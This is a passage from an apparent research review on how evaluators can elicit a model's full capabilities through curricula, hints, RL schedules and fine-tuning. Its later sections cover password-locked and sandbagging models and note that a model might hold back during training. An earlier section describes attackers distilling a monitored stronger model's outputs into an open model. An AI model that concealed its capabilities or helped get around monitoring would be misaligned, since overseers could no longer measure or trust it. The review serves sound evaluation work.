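The curriculum also gave the models worked solutions, which ordinary RLVR did not. A worked solution can show a model a method it would never have found by itself, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation increases the number of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues compared only the untrained model, ordinary RLVR and the full method, so their results do not separate the effect of the solutions from the effect of the choice of problems.

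One useful further run would fine-tune the model on the same solutions and then apply ordinary GRPO to the whole training set, which would show how much choosing a range helps. Another would choose the ranges in the same way but leave out the teacher. If that run matched the full method, an attacker would not need a stronger model.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, come closer to separating the two effects. Of their 2,000 competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B failed 147 in all 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO training on the full set, the model still failed more than 75% of those 147 in all eight attempts. Progress on these problems had stopped after 300 to 400 steps, so a longer run would probably not have helped much.

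Their curriculum uses hints that shrink. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model, wrote a step-by-step solution to each problem, and the student saw some opening part of it before producing its own complete answer. Before any training, the hints had a large effect on how many of the 147 problems the student solved within eight attempts:

| Share of the teacher's solution shown | Problems solved |
|---|---|
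| None | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 34.0% |
| Half | 53.6% |
| Three quarters | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

A hint thus turns a problem that gives no signal into one on which some attempts succeed and others fail. Zhu and Han trained the student only on 128 problems that the teacher had solved correctly. Each problem has a maximum hint length, which starts at the full solution. Each time a problem comes up, the program picks a random hint length from zero to the maximum. If at least half of the student's eight attempts succeed, that length becomes the new maximum, which never rises. For a ten-step solution, the chance of practising without a hint starts at 1 in 11, rises to 1 in 5 when the maximum falls to four steps, and reaches 100% when the maximum is zero.

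They compared this schedule with two others that used the same problems and the same solutions. One mixed five hint lengths in equal proportion throughout. The other, AdaBack, shortened the hint after success and lengthened it after failure. They tested every model without hints. The table shows the average score over nine benchmarks, which included some science questions:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
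|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 22.9% |
| Ordinary GRPO, 2,000 problems | 44.3% | 31.3% |
| Mixed hint lengths, 128 problems | 45.2% | 30.6% |
| AdaBack, 128 problems | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| Hints that only shrink, 128 problems | 47.3% | 34.0% |

The teacher's information is the same in the last three rows, so the differences between them come from the schedule. The best schedule beat random mixing by 2.1 points on the larger model and 3.4 on the smaller one. For the smaller model, hints beat ordinary GRPO only with some schedules.

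Zhu and Han also fine-tuned the larger model directly on the teacher's solutions, which raised its average to only 39.8%. Copying the solutions was evidently not enough, but the comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven because fine-tuning took about 15 minutes on two chips, while each reinforcement learning run took about 90 hours on eight.

The pattern was similar at large $k$. On the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the larger model's pass@256 was 57.8% before training, 60.0% after ordinary GRPO and 70.0% after training with shrinking hints, a difference of nine problems between the two kinds of training. AdaBack came within 3.3 points of the best schedule, so either schedule gave most of the advantage over ordinary GRPO.

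Another test used 22 new problems that the untrained model had failed in all 64 attempts. The model's first-attempt score on them rose from 0.6% to 23.9% with ordinary GRPO and to 31.8% with shrinking hints. Ordinary training made substantial progress even on problems that had seemed impossible, and the hints added less than the main comparison suggests.

The experiment leaves out two useful controls. Ordinary GRPO on the same 128 problems would show how much of the gain depends on the hints and how much on the choice of problems, although the lack of signal makes a large gain from the problems alone unlikely. A curriculum of easier problems with no teacher would show whether the model could learn to solve the hard ones that way. Easier problems alone were enough for the arithmetic problems of Ran-Milo and colleagues, but neither experiment shows whether they would be enough for competition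 mathematics.

### Letting an AI run the curriculum

People designed both these schedules before training began. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave much of this work to an AI. Every ten training steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reads records of the student's attempts, looks for recurring mistakes and revises the help in the student's prompts. It can write general advice for a type of task or change how much of a solution the student sees for a particular problem. The system tests new advice on held-out tasks before GPT-5.5 decides whether to keep it. On average, at least half the training groups get no general advice, so that the student also practises without it. The final test offers no help of any kind.

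For mathematics, the solutions came from an existing data set, and GPT-5.5 adjusted the share that the student saw. That share averaged 28.7% at the start, rose to 33.7% over the first 100 steps and fell to 26.7% by the end. The results were modest:

| Student | Before this training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Best method with human-designed hints | AutoScaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.8% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.1% |
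| Nemotron-1.5B | 53.1% | 60.4% | 61.1% | 62.4% |

AutoScaffold's main gain over human-designed hints was shorter training. Nemotron-1.5B took 350 steps with AutoScaffold, compared with 1,100 with the earlier hint method and 2,000 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The reported scores measure average accuracy, so they do not show whether the student can solve problems it previously could not solve even with many attempts (large $k$).

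Zhang and colleagues tested the system's parts separately only on simulated household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away. The full system succeeded on 93.9% of these tasks and ordinary reinforcement learning on 86.7%. When GPT-5.5's advice was used in training without first being tested on held-out tasks, success fell to 79.8%. A fixed set of advice from an earlier project gave 78.6%, and both results were worse than training with no advice.

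To isolate the value of revising the advice, they took copies of the same partly trained student and trained each for 20 more steps with the new advice, the old advice or none. The new advice gave the best result at every point they tested. They did not repeat this for mathematics, so how much of the gain there comes from adjusting the hints is unknown.

GPT-5.5 cost only a few dollars per run. The chips for training cost far more, but tailoring a curriculum has usually also required an expert to study the model's mistakes and redesign the tasks. If an AI can do this work cheaply, evaluators have less reason to rely on a default training recipe, and attackers need less expertise to improve on it.

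### When an attacker can use a stronger model

When a teacher supplies solutions, it is hard to tell whether ordering the problems helps. For a risk assessment, however, the teacher is part of the training method, and the resulting score counts if an attacker can afford the solutions.

The more relevant attacker has only partial access to a stronger model, since someone with free use of one that can do the dangerous task would usually have no need to train a weaker one. A company may offer the stronger model through a service that monitors users, refuses some requests and can close accounts, whereas anyone can run an open-weight model in private. An attacker might collect the stronger model's solutions to harmless-looking parts of a task and use them to train the open model. The experiments suggest that a small number could be enough, since Zhu and Han used 128 solutions and Cai and colleagues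 at most 103 per model. However, those experiments used mathematics problems with answers that a program could check, and a dangerous task may offer neither reliable solutions nor an easy way to check answers.

The teacher also has to be competent. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 136 of the 147 problems that the student had failed to solve. A developer testing the most capable model has no stronger AI to use as a teacher, so these results apply less directly to that model at release. If its weights are public, the results will apply more directly over time, because later models can write the solutions that nobody could supply at first.

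Even if RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely, that can be enough to make a model dangerous. An attacker who can test attempts automatically and undetected may need just one success in 256. But someone following a long laboratory procedure cannot repeat it 256 times, so a rise in first-attempt success from 10% to 28%, like the one Yue and colleagues measured in mathematics, could matter more to them than any change in pass@256.

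## Reasoning tests where the order of examples made no difference

The best curricula in mathematics also gave the model hints or selected its problems, so their results show little about the effect of order. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues tested order alone. They chose tasks in which long problems contain shorter ones, where an easy-to-hard order ought to help most, and found no reliable gain over random shuffling. This is the strongest evidence that evaluators lose little by ignoring order. Every run included some easy problems, so the study doesn't show whether evaluators can leave those out too.

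### Three kinds of problem, five schedules

Mordig and colleagues generated problems whose difficulty they could count exactly:

- LinearDepth problems are chains of arithmetic. Suppose Ann has 20 litres of milk, which is 16 more than Ben, and Cara has 19 more than Ben. Finding Cara's amount takes two steps, so the difficulty is 2.
- PartWhole problems ask for a total, such as the number of phones that several people own between them. The difficulty is the number of quantities to add.
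- Knights-and-knaves puzzles have characters who always tell the truth or always lie, and the solver must work out who is who from their claims. The difficulty is the number of characters.

They trained on the lower levels and tested on those levels and on harder ones:

| Problems | Training levels | Harder test levels | Problems drawn during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearDepth | 1 to 5 | 6 to 18 | about 49,000 |
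| PartWhole | 2 to 10 | 11 to 19 | about 41,000 |
| Knights and knaves | 3 to 6 | 7 to 10 | about 10,000 |

Mordig and colleagues compared four training schedules with a baseline of mixed training. Two schedules used one difficulty level at a time, either from easy to hard (a naive curriculum) or from hard to easy. The other two kept the earlier levels as they added new ones, again in either direction. All five had the same number of training steps. The researchers trained six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 9 billion weights, by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and by reinforcement learning, mainly GRPO.

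The table gives the share of the hardest test problems that four of the models solved before and after GRPO:

| Test problems | Model | Before training | Mixed training | Naive curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearDepth, 11 or more steps | Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| | Qwen3 1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| PartWhole, 16 or more quantities | Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 53% | 52% |
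| | Llama 3.2 3B | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 51% | 59% | 58% |

Training often helped a great deal, but the order of examples hardly mattered. The other schedules gave similar results, as did supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning sometimes left models worse at the harder PartWhole problems and puzzles than they were before training. The length of the models' answers did not depend on the schedule either.

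Each level had 128 test problems, so each LinearDepth figure in the table is based on about 1,000 answers, and chance could produce a difference of up to about four points. The results therefore rule out a large effect of order on these tasks, but not a small one.

The naive curriculum also caused no visible forgetting. Llama 3.2 1B trained only on five-step problems for the last third of LinearDepth, yet it still solved 98% of one-step problems afterwards. A five-step problem contains one-step problems, so the model never stopped practising them. But the small code models of Naïr and colleagues became much worse at easy programs after their curriculum stopped including them.

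Mordig and colleagues did not test target-only training or any schedule that adapts to the model's progress. They also point out that they compared final scores, so a curriculum could still speed up learning.

### Other experiments on order

In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that mixing easy and hard tasks worked better than an easy-to-hard schedule with three stages, which worked better than one with six. They trained a small language model from scratch on invented stories about objects that change hands, then used GRPO on 220,000 further tasks. Harder tasks had longer chains of events or more distracting ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that every change of stage hurts training, because the model forgets some of what it learned and uses part of its training to adjust to the new tasks.

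However, the comparison covers the whole range of difficulty, and the staged schedules did help on the harder tasks. Evaluators usually care about the hardest tasks and can accept that a model forgets some easy ones, so an average over all levels may understate how useful a curriculum is to them.

Order can also change scores without any consistent pattern. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems in different orders. When they sorted the problems by the number of reasoning steps, the results included these:

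| Model and test | Shuffled | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school word problems (GSM8K) | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, competition problems (MATH) | 21.7% | 25.8% | 19.5% |

The best order depended on the model, the test and the measure of difficulty. Jia and colleagues compared eight orderings based on problem difficulty with shuffled data, using three models and five tests. That makes 120 comparisons for this family of measures alone, so a few of the large differences are probably luck. An evaluator could not have predicted the best order, but could try several and keep the highest score on held-out problems.

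Results from pre-training are also mixed. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), one ordering raised accuracy on one grammatical construction by about 9 points on average but had no effect on the largest model (410 million weights). Another ordering lowered accuracy on a different construction by about 14 points.

*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports a clearer benefit. The experimenters took the data that three successful curricula had used up to their best point, shuffled it and trained again. Training on the shuffled data beat the random baseline, so the choice of data helped. Training on it in the original order did better still, so the order also helped.

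### The E2H Reasoner

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Mordig and colleagues. The paper's method, the E2H (easy-to-hard) Reasoner, gradually shifts training from easy problems to hard ones. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

The problems had four levels of difficulty: trivial, easy, medium and hard. In the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld, problems at these levels require plans of one, two, four and six moves, respectively. In Countdown, they involve combining two, three, four and five numbers. For MATH, the levels are the first four of the benchmark's five.

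The program picks a level at random for each training problem, with probabilities that change during the run. In the Gaussian version, the probability of level $k$ (0 for trivial, 3 for hard) at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$S(t,k) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(x_t-k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad x_t = 3\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\beta}$$

The centre $x_t$ moves from 0 to 3. A larger $\sigma$ mixes more levels, and a smaller $\beta$ shifts training away from the easy levels sooner. With $\beta = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.75$, the share of trivial problems in training drops from 69% at the start to 4% after a tenth of the run. A cosine version, which has no settings to tune, lowers their share from 50% to zero over the whole run.

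The table shows how Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did on the hard level of each task after 1,600 GRPO steps:

| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.1% | 17.6% |
| Hard problems only | 0.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| Mixed | 26.3% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| One level at a time | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Cosine | 0.0% | 15.8% | 47.6% |
| Gaussian, $\beta=0.25$, $\sigma=0.75$ | 32.9% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
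| Gaussian, $\beta=0.5$, $\sigma=0.5$ | 10.5% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Gaussian, $\beta=0.75$, $\sigma=0.25$ | 2.0% | 17.1% | 46.7% |

On Blocksworld, adding easier problems took the model from complete failure to 26.3%, and the best schedule added only 6.6 points more. On Countdown, adding easier problems did not improve performance on the hard level, but the right schedule more than doubled the score. An evaluator who used mixed training would have come within 6.6 points of the best Blocksworld score but measured less than half of the best Countdown score.

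Parashar and colleagues argue that easy problems help at first but must fade out, because otherwise the model settles into short answers and shortcuts that work only on easy problems. The Gaussian results on Blocksworld fit this, since faster schedules scored higher. Hard problems became the most common level after 48% of the run in the fastest schedule, 69% in the next and 78% in the slowest. But mixed training never reduces the share of easy problems, and it beat two of the three Gaussian schedules, so fading them out may help but is not essential.

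The cosine schedule isolates the effect of order better because it uses 3,200 problems from each level, the same number as mixed training. On Blocksworld, it scored zero, compared with 26.3% for mixed training. With the slightly larger Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the result reversed, and the cosine schedule scored 52.0%, compared with 38.8% for mixed training.

The larger model did best without any easier problems. After training on hard Blocksworld problems alone, it solved 72.4% of them, compared with 53.3% after the best Gaussian schedule. It had solved 1% before training, which may have been just enough for reinforcement learning to get started. But Llama 3.2 3B also began at 1% and scored zero after the same training, so starting at 1% does not guarantee that the model will learn. An evaluator who has switched to a curriculum should therefore still try target-only training.

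The gaps between schedules on MATH are too small to mean much. Some of the paper's results differ by larger amounts between tables. For example, after mixed training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solves 41.7% of hard Countdown problems in one table and 23.6% in another.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree less when the same schedules are compared. Neither found that a naive curriculum reliably beats mixed training. In the E2H experiments, the effect of training on one difficulty level at a time varied with the task and the model. On hard Countdown problems, for example, it beat mixed training by 13.4 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct but trailed it by 36.7 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Parashar and colleagues emphasize gains from schedules whose pace they tuned, and Mordig and colleagues tested no such schedules.

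The tasks also differed in how often the models could solve them before training:

| | *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* | E2H Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, 0.6 to 9 billion weights | Three main ones, 1.5 to 3 billion weights |
| Main baseline | Mixed training | Mixed training |
| Initial success on the hardest training level | LinearDepth 39–98%, PartWhole 4–93% | Blocksworld 0–1%, Countdown 0–0.5%, MATH 18–33% |
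| Size of the steps between levels | One step, quantity or character | One or two moves, one number, or one benchmark level |
| Problems drawn during training | About 10,000 to 49,000 | 12,800 |

A model's initial success rate explains much of the pattern. A model that already solves a fair share of the hard problems gets useful rewards from them immediately, so it has less need to start with easier ones. The E2H results fit this explanation. For the smallest model, the best schedule beat mixed training by 2.4 points on MATH and 22.9 points on Countdown.

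*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) supports the same conclusion. For three models, reinforcement learning on only medium-difficulty problems beat training on the full set by 0.5 to 1.0 points, averaged over several benchmarks. Training on only hard problems lowered the averages by 1.1 to 11.2 points. Using training problems that the model sometimes solved mattered far more than small refinements in how they were chosen.

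However, order can make no difference even when initial success is low. Llama 3.2 1B initially solved 4% of PartWhole problems with ten quantities, and mixed training and the naive curriculum both raised this to 94%. Adding ten numbers is much like adding nine, and the model already solved most of the problems with six or fewer. But a Countdown problem with five numbers has many more combinations than one with four, so success on the smaller problem may help less with the larger one. This could explain the difference, but neither study tested it. It would also fit the factory puzzles, where REGEX prepared a model for HAS but COMPR did not.

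### Why short training runs may be different

Experiments on image recognition suggest another reason why curricula help in some studies and not in others. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They rated each image's difficulty by how reliably networks that had not trained on it classified it. Training began with part of the data and added the rest on one of 180 schedules, either from easy to hard, from hard to easy or at random.

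Many of these schedules beat the average result of ordinary training. But with 540 combinations of order and timetable, some will do well by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore ran ordinary training 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three, and used the best group average as a baseline. No schedule improved on this baseline by a statistically significant amount. The three orders did about equally well, and the random order had the best average on one data set.

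The E2H comparison lacks this precaution. Its main results use the best of three Gaussian settings for each task, while mixed training had only one setting. Luck is unlikely to explain the 22.9-point gain on Countdown, but it could explain the small gains on MATH.

Standard runs in the image experiments took 35,200 steps, or 100 passes through the data. Wu and colleagues then shortened the training:

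| Training steps | Passes through the data | Did easy-to-hard order beat ordinary training? |
|---|---|---|
| 35,200 | 100 | No |
| 17,600 | 50 | No |
| 1,760 | 5 | Yes |
| 352 | 1 | Yes, by more |

Hard-to-easy order did not help in the short runs. In the shortest ones, adding images in random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the benefit came from starting with a small set and reusing it. On a larger collection of food photographs, a curriculum again gave no gain in standard runs but a clear gain in short runs.

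Evaluations may be closer to the short runs. A company that tests a model before release has a deadline and limited chips, and a single reinforcement learning run can take days. If the score is still rising when the run ends, a better schedule might have raised it further in the same time. Someone who later downloads the weights could match or exceed that result by training longer on shuffled data.

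This is an inference from image classifiers trained from scratch, and Wu and colleagues caution against applying their conclusions to dissimilar tasks. The knights-and-knaves experiment is also a counterexample, since its reinforcement learning runs had only about 40 updates and still showed no benefit from order. "Short" has to mean short compared with the time the model needs to learn the task. An evaluator can check whether a run was short in this sense by seeing whether the score had levelled off, although scores in reinforcement learning can also plateau for a long time before they improve.

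Curricula also helped when Wu and colleagues gave between 20% and 80% of the training images random labels. The benefit came largely from avoiding bad data, since at two of the noise levels the best timetables never used the mislabelled images. Evaluators may face a similar problem when they cannot grade attempts reliably, as with a laboratory plan that nobody can safely carry out. Removing doubtful grades might then help more than sorting the tasks.

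### How a shuffled training set produces its own order

Wu and colleagues also found that networks trained on shuffled images learn them in a similar order across repeated runs and related network designs. They call this order an implicit curriculum. A trainer who sorts the examples may therefore only reproduce the order in which the network would have learned them anyway.

Huang and colleagues developed a theory of the same effect for RLVR. In their task, the model receives a starting state and a list of $L$ instructions, and must apply the instructions in the right sequence. It can already carry out any single instruction but has to learn which one comes next. It earns a reward only if the final state is correct.

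Let $\Delta$ be roughly the probability that the model gets a single step right. (More exactly, it is how far this probability exceeds that of an unrelated wrong state.) Once learning is under way, the model solves about $\Delta^L$ of the problems of length $L$, and the gradient from those problems is proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

The first factor is tiny when the model almost never completes a problem, and the second is tiny when it has nothing left to learn. The values for three lengths show how the source of the gradient shifts during training:

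| $\Delta$ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | Almost zero |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At first, the model learns almost entirely from the short problems. This improves a skill that longer problems also use, so the model soon starts learning from 15-step problems, and then from 45-step problems. Nobody has to schedule this, because problems that are still too hard barely change the weights.

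For simplicity, the table uses the same $\Delta$ for every length. In the theory, longer problems have a lower $\Delta$ because the model has more instructions to choose from. If the next length is only a few times longer, the model starts learning from it while still learning from the shorter one. If it is far longer, the model has almost perfected the short problems before the long ones become learnable. By then the short problems provide very little gradient, so progress is slow and the score on long problems stays near zero for a long time before it jumps.

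Let $R$ be the ratio between neighbouring lengths, $C$ a limit on the lengths that the model can learn from directly, and $d$ the number of possible states. Compared with a training set that has very large gaps, moderate gaps shorten the total training time by at least a factor of about

$$d^{\,C^2/(C+R)}$$

The guaranteed saving shrinks as $R$ grows, since each step up in length is then harder to make.

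Huang and colleagues checked this with a small transformer. When trained on one length at a time, it learned 5-step problems but made almost no progress on 15-step or 45-step ones. When training mixed all three lengths, progress on each length led to progress on the next. When training mixed only 5-step and 35-step problems, the score on the 35-step ones stayed near zero throughout, even though they are shorter than the 45-step problems in the first mixture.

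An explicit order is therefore redundant when four conditions hold:

- The model sometimes solves the easiest training problems.
- Difficulty rises from there to the target without large gaps.
- The easier problems practise the skills that the target needs.
- The run is long enough for progress to reach the hardest level.

The LinearDepth experiment appears to meet all four conditions, which would explain why the schedule made no difference. Theory also supports leaving the data shuffled, since Ran-Milo and colleagues proved for a simpler task that a fixed share of unordered easy problems is enough. Not every task meets all four conditions, however. Huang and colleagues varied only problem length, whereas a harder task in practice may also need knowledge or planning that no shorter version requires.

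When one of the conditions fails, sorting the data does not always solve the problem. If the run is too short, a schedule may save time. But if the training set jumps from 5-step problems to 35-step ones, putting the 5-step problems first leaves the same gap, and the trainer needs new problems in between. An evaluator with only a few full-length tasks has to write easier ones before their order can matter.

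## Hidden and missing skills in fine-tuned language models

An evaluator can also fine-tune the model on a few good answers to full-length tasks, without using easier ones. The main evidence that this works comes from experiments in which researchers hid a skill in a model and then often recovered it with a handful of examples. It is less clear that so few examples would teach a model a skill it lacks.

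### A skill behind a password

The standard way to hide a skill comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024). In the coding version, the researchers fine-tuned a capable model with 7 billion weights to write good code when the prompt contained a password, which was an innocuous sentence at the start and end. When the password was missing or wrong, the model learned to imitate the poor code of Pythia-1B, a much weaker model.

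The password shows what the model can really do, which an ordinary evaluation never reveals. Greenblatt and colleagues could therefore fine-tune the model without the password and see how much of the hidden performance came back:

| Task | Good answers needed | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Often one | Close to the level with the password |
| Competition mathematics | Often one | Close to the level with the password |
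| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | Few | Well short of the level with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions | A few hundred | Close to the level with the password |

Training on multiple-choice questions probably took more examples because each answer is a single letter. A page of working code gives the model far more information about which behaviour to adopt, and is harder to memorize.

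The shortfall on code mistakes came largely from the choice of demonstrations. The locked model's best explanations were better than the reference explanations that Greenblatt and colleagues used for fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned on explanations from the strong version of the model instead, they recovered nearly all of the performance.

Mediocre demonstrations also recovered only part of the models' hidden skill. Locked models fine-tuned on solutions from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their own hidden level, however many solutions they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude to bring out dangerous skills.

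Unlocking one kind of problem often unlocked others. For example, fine-tuning on algebra restored performance in other areas of mathematics, even when each area had its own password.

### Rewards without good answers

When a skill exceeds what people can demonstrate, there may be no good answers to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried to unlock the models using only a right-or-wrong verdict on each attempt. In one method, expert iteration, the model attempts 640 problems and the trainer fine-tunes it on 64 of the attempts, taking correct ones first and filling any remaining places at random. The researchers repeated this 50 times.

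Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and explaining mistakes, as long as the locked model still succeeded occasionally. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and rarely got the right answer. It generally failed on models that had learned to output random text when the password was missing.

The arithmetic is similar to that of the factory puzzles. If 1% of attempts succeed, a round of 640 contains about six correct answers. The trainer keeps all six, so correct answers make up about 10% of the new training set, ten times their share among the attempts. If 1 in 10,000 attempts succeeds, only about one round in 16 contains a correct answer, and all 50 rounds together produce about three correct answers among 3,200 training examples.

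These models had the skill throughout, so a flat score in reinforcement learning does not show whether a skill is hidden or missing. Fine-tuning first on just 16 outside solutions of middling quality often let the model reach high accuracy in fewer steps.

### Larger models and harder locks

Hofstätter and colleagues made the skills harder to recover in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by adding circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. Careful prompting still recovered much of the hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the coding ability of the circuit-broken models.

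*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, based on a 70-billion-weight version of Llama. Sandbagging means concealing a capability during an evaluation. Training for many passes on a single correct demonstration recovered the full hidden performance of every locked model, as long as the demonstration came from the task on which the model underperformed. Demonstrations from other tasks unlocked a model that underperformed on many tasks, but not one that hid only its skill at a set of hacking challenges.

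On those challenges, one demonstration would have raised the second model's score by about 35 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13. Models that were hiding nothing sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions. A gain after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model was hiding something. It also doesn't show whether the training brought out an existing skill or created a new one, as Li and Liu argue for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

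A model might also hold back during the training itself, in which case fine-tuning could miss a skill that the model has.

More recent results on these artificial locks are mixed. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and found that fine-tuning was still the most reliable method that changes a model's weights. But *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports much worse results for fine-tuning on two locked Mistral models. The table gives accuracy after each method. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

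| Method | Locked base model | Locked chat model | Circuit-broken base model | Circuit-broken chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Intervening on networks of attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The locked models had the skill, because five examples in the prompt brought it out, but the fine-tuning recipes failed to do so. Full fine-tuning of the locked base model had a spread of 17 points around its average over five runs, so a single unlucky run could have suggested that the model had almost no hidden skill. On the circuit-broken base model, however, fine-tuning did about twice as well as the five examples.

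### Why a hidden skill returns so quickly

To find the mechanism behind the locking, Le and colleagues compared a model's internal activity with and without the password and found a direction along which the two states differed. In one small Qwen model, the position along this direction was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. They then moved the activity from the locked value towards the unlocked one. Accuracy stayed low for roughly the first half of the distance, rose steeply at about 61%, and then levelled off.

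The lock works much like a switch. Setting the activity at a few layers to its unlocked value, without any training, recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance across the eleven models. The same operation failed on circuit-broken models, so not every lock is this simple.

Some ordinary fine-tuning may work in a similar way. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* compares pre-trained models with their fully fine-tuned versions. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. A hundred weights leave little room for a complicated new skill, so much of the gain probably came from skills the models already had.

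When the model lacks the knowledge, there is no switch to flip. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measured the difference with models that were supposed to lack a certain body of knowledge. One had learned it and then undergone unlearning, a treatment meant to remove it. Another had never seen the relevant data because the trainers had filtered it out. Both then received the same kind of fine-tuning on the missing material:

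| Model | Fine-tuning steps to reach the level of an unfiltered model | Text on the missing subject |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the knowledge, then unlearned it | 50 or fewer | 13 million tokens |
| Never saw the data | 350 | 92 million tokens |

The unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge. The second model needed about seven times as much training, but it succeeded with plain fine-tuning, without a curriculum. A run of 50 steps would have revealed the hidden knowledge but underestimated what the second model could learn.

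Donoway and colleagues turn this difference in training effort into a measure, the excess description length:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the trained model's average loss on new examples. If the loss is measured in bits, the sum estimates how much useful information the model has absorbed.

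Two models can have the same scores before and after fine-tuning but absorb very different amounts of information. Suppose both start by guessing at random on questions with four options, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.5 bits. If the first has a hidden skill and drops to 0.5 bits after four examples, its excess description length is 4 × 1.5, or 6 bits. If the second has to learn the skill and improves steadily over 2,000 examples, its excess description length is about 1,500 bits.

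However, the measure depends on the training recipe. If the loss stays at 2 bits throughout, the sum is zero, whether the skill is unlearnable or that recipe fails to teach it.

Easy recovery of hidden skills is weak evidence that fine-tuning can easily teach a model skills it lacks but could learn. A few good answers can select a behaviour already in the weights, but they may not contain enough information to build a new one. If the new skill depends on a chain of intermediate steps, more full-length examples may not be enough either. Greenblatt and colleagues explicitly leave out very large fine-tuning runs that teach models new capabilities. Password-locked models are therefore a positive control (a test of the method on a skill known to be obtainable) only for hidden skills.

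### Two permutations at once

*Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs* (meemi and Järviniemi, 2024), an experiment on GPT-3.5, shows how hard it is to interpret a failed run when nobody knows whether the skill is obtainable. The experiment investigated how much reasoning a model can do without writing any intermediate steps. Such reasoning matters for safety because people cannot read it.

The task used two permutations of the numbers 1 to 6, called $f$ and $g$, both written out in the prompt. Suppose $f$ sends 3 to 1 and 1 to 5, while $g$ sends 5 to 3 and 3 to 6. To compute $f(f(3)) + g(g(5))$, the model has to follow $f$ from 3 to 1 to 5, follow $g$ from 5 to 3 to 6, and answer 11 straight away. This is the (2,2) case, because it applies each permutation twice.

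GPT-3.5 did poorly at first, so the experimenters made the problem easier to learn. They cut the permutations from 30 numbers to 6 and added variants with zero, one or two applications of each permutation. The training set had 900 examples in total, an average of about 100 per variant. The fine-tuned model did as follows:

| Applications of $f$ and $g$ | Result |
|---|---|
| (1,1) | About 100% |
| (0,2) and (1,2) | Better than guessing |
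| (2,0) and (2,1) | Not learned |
| (2,2) | Not learned |

Several other attempts with hundreds of examples also failed on (2,2). The experimenters found no evidence of parallel reasoning and called the results quite preliminary.

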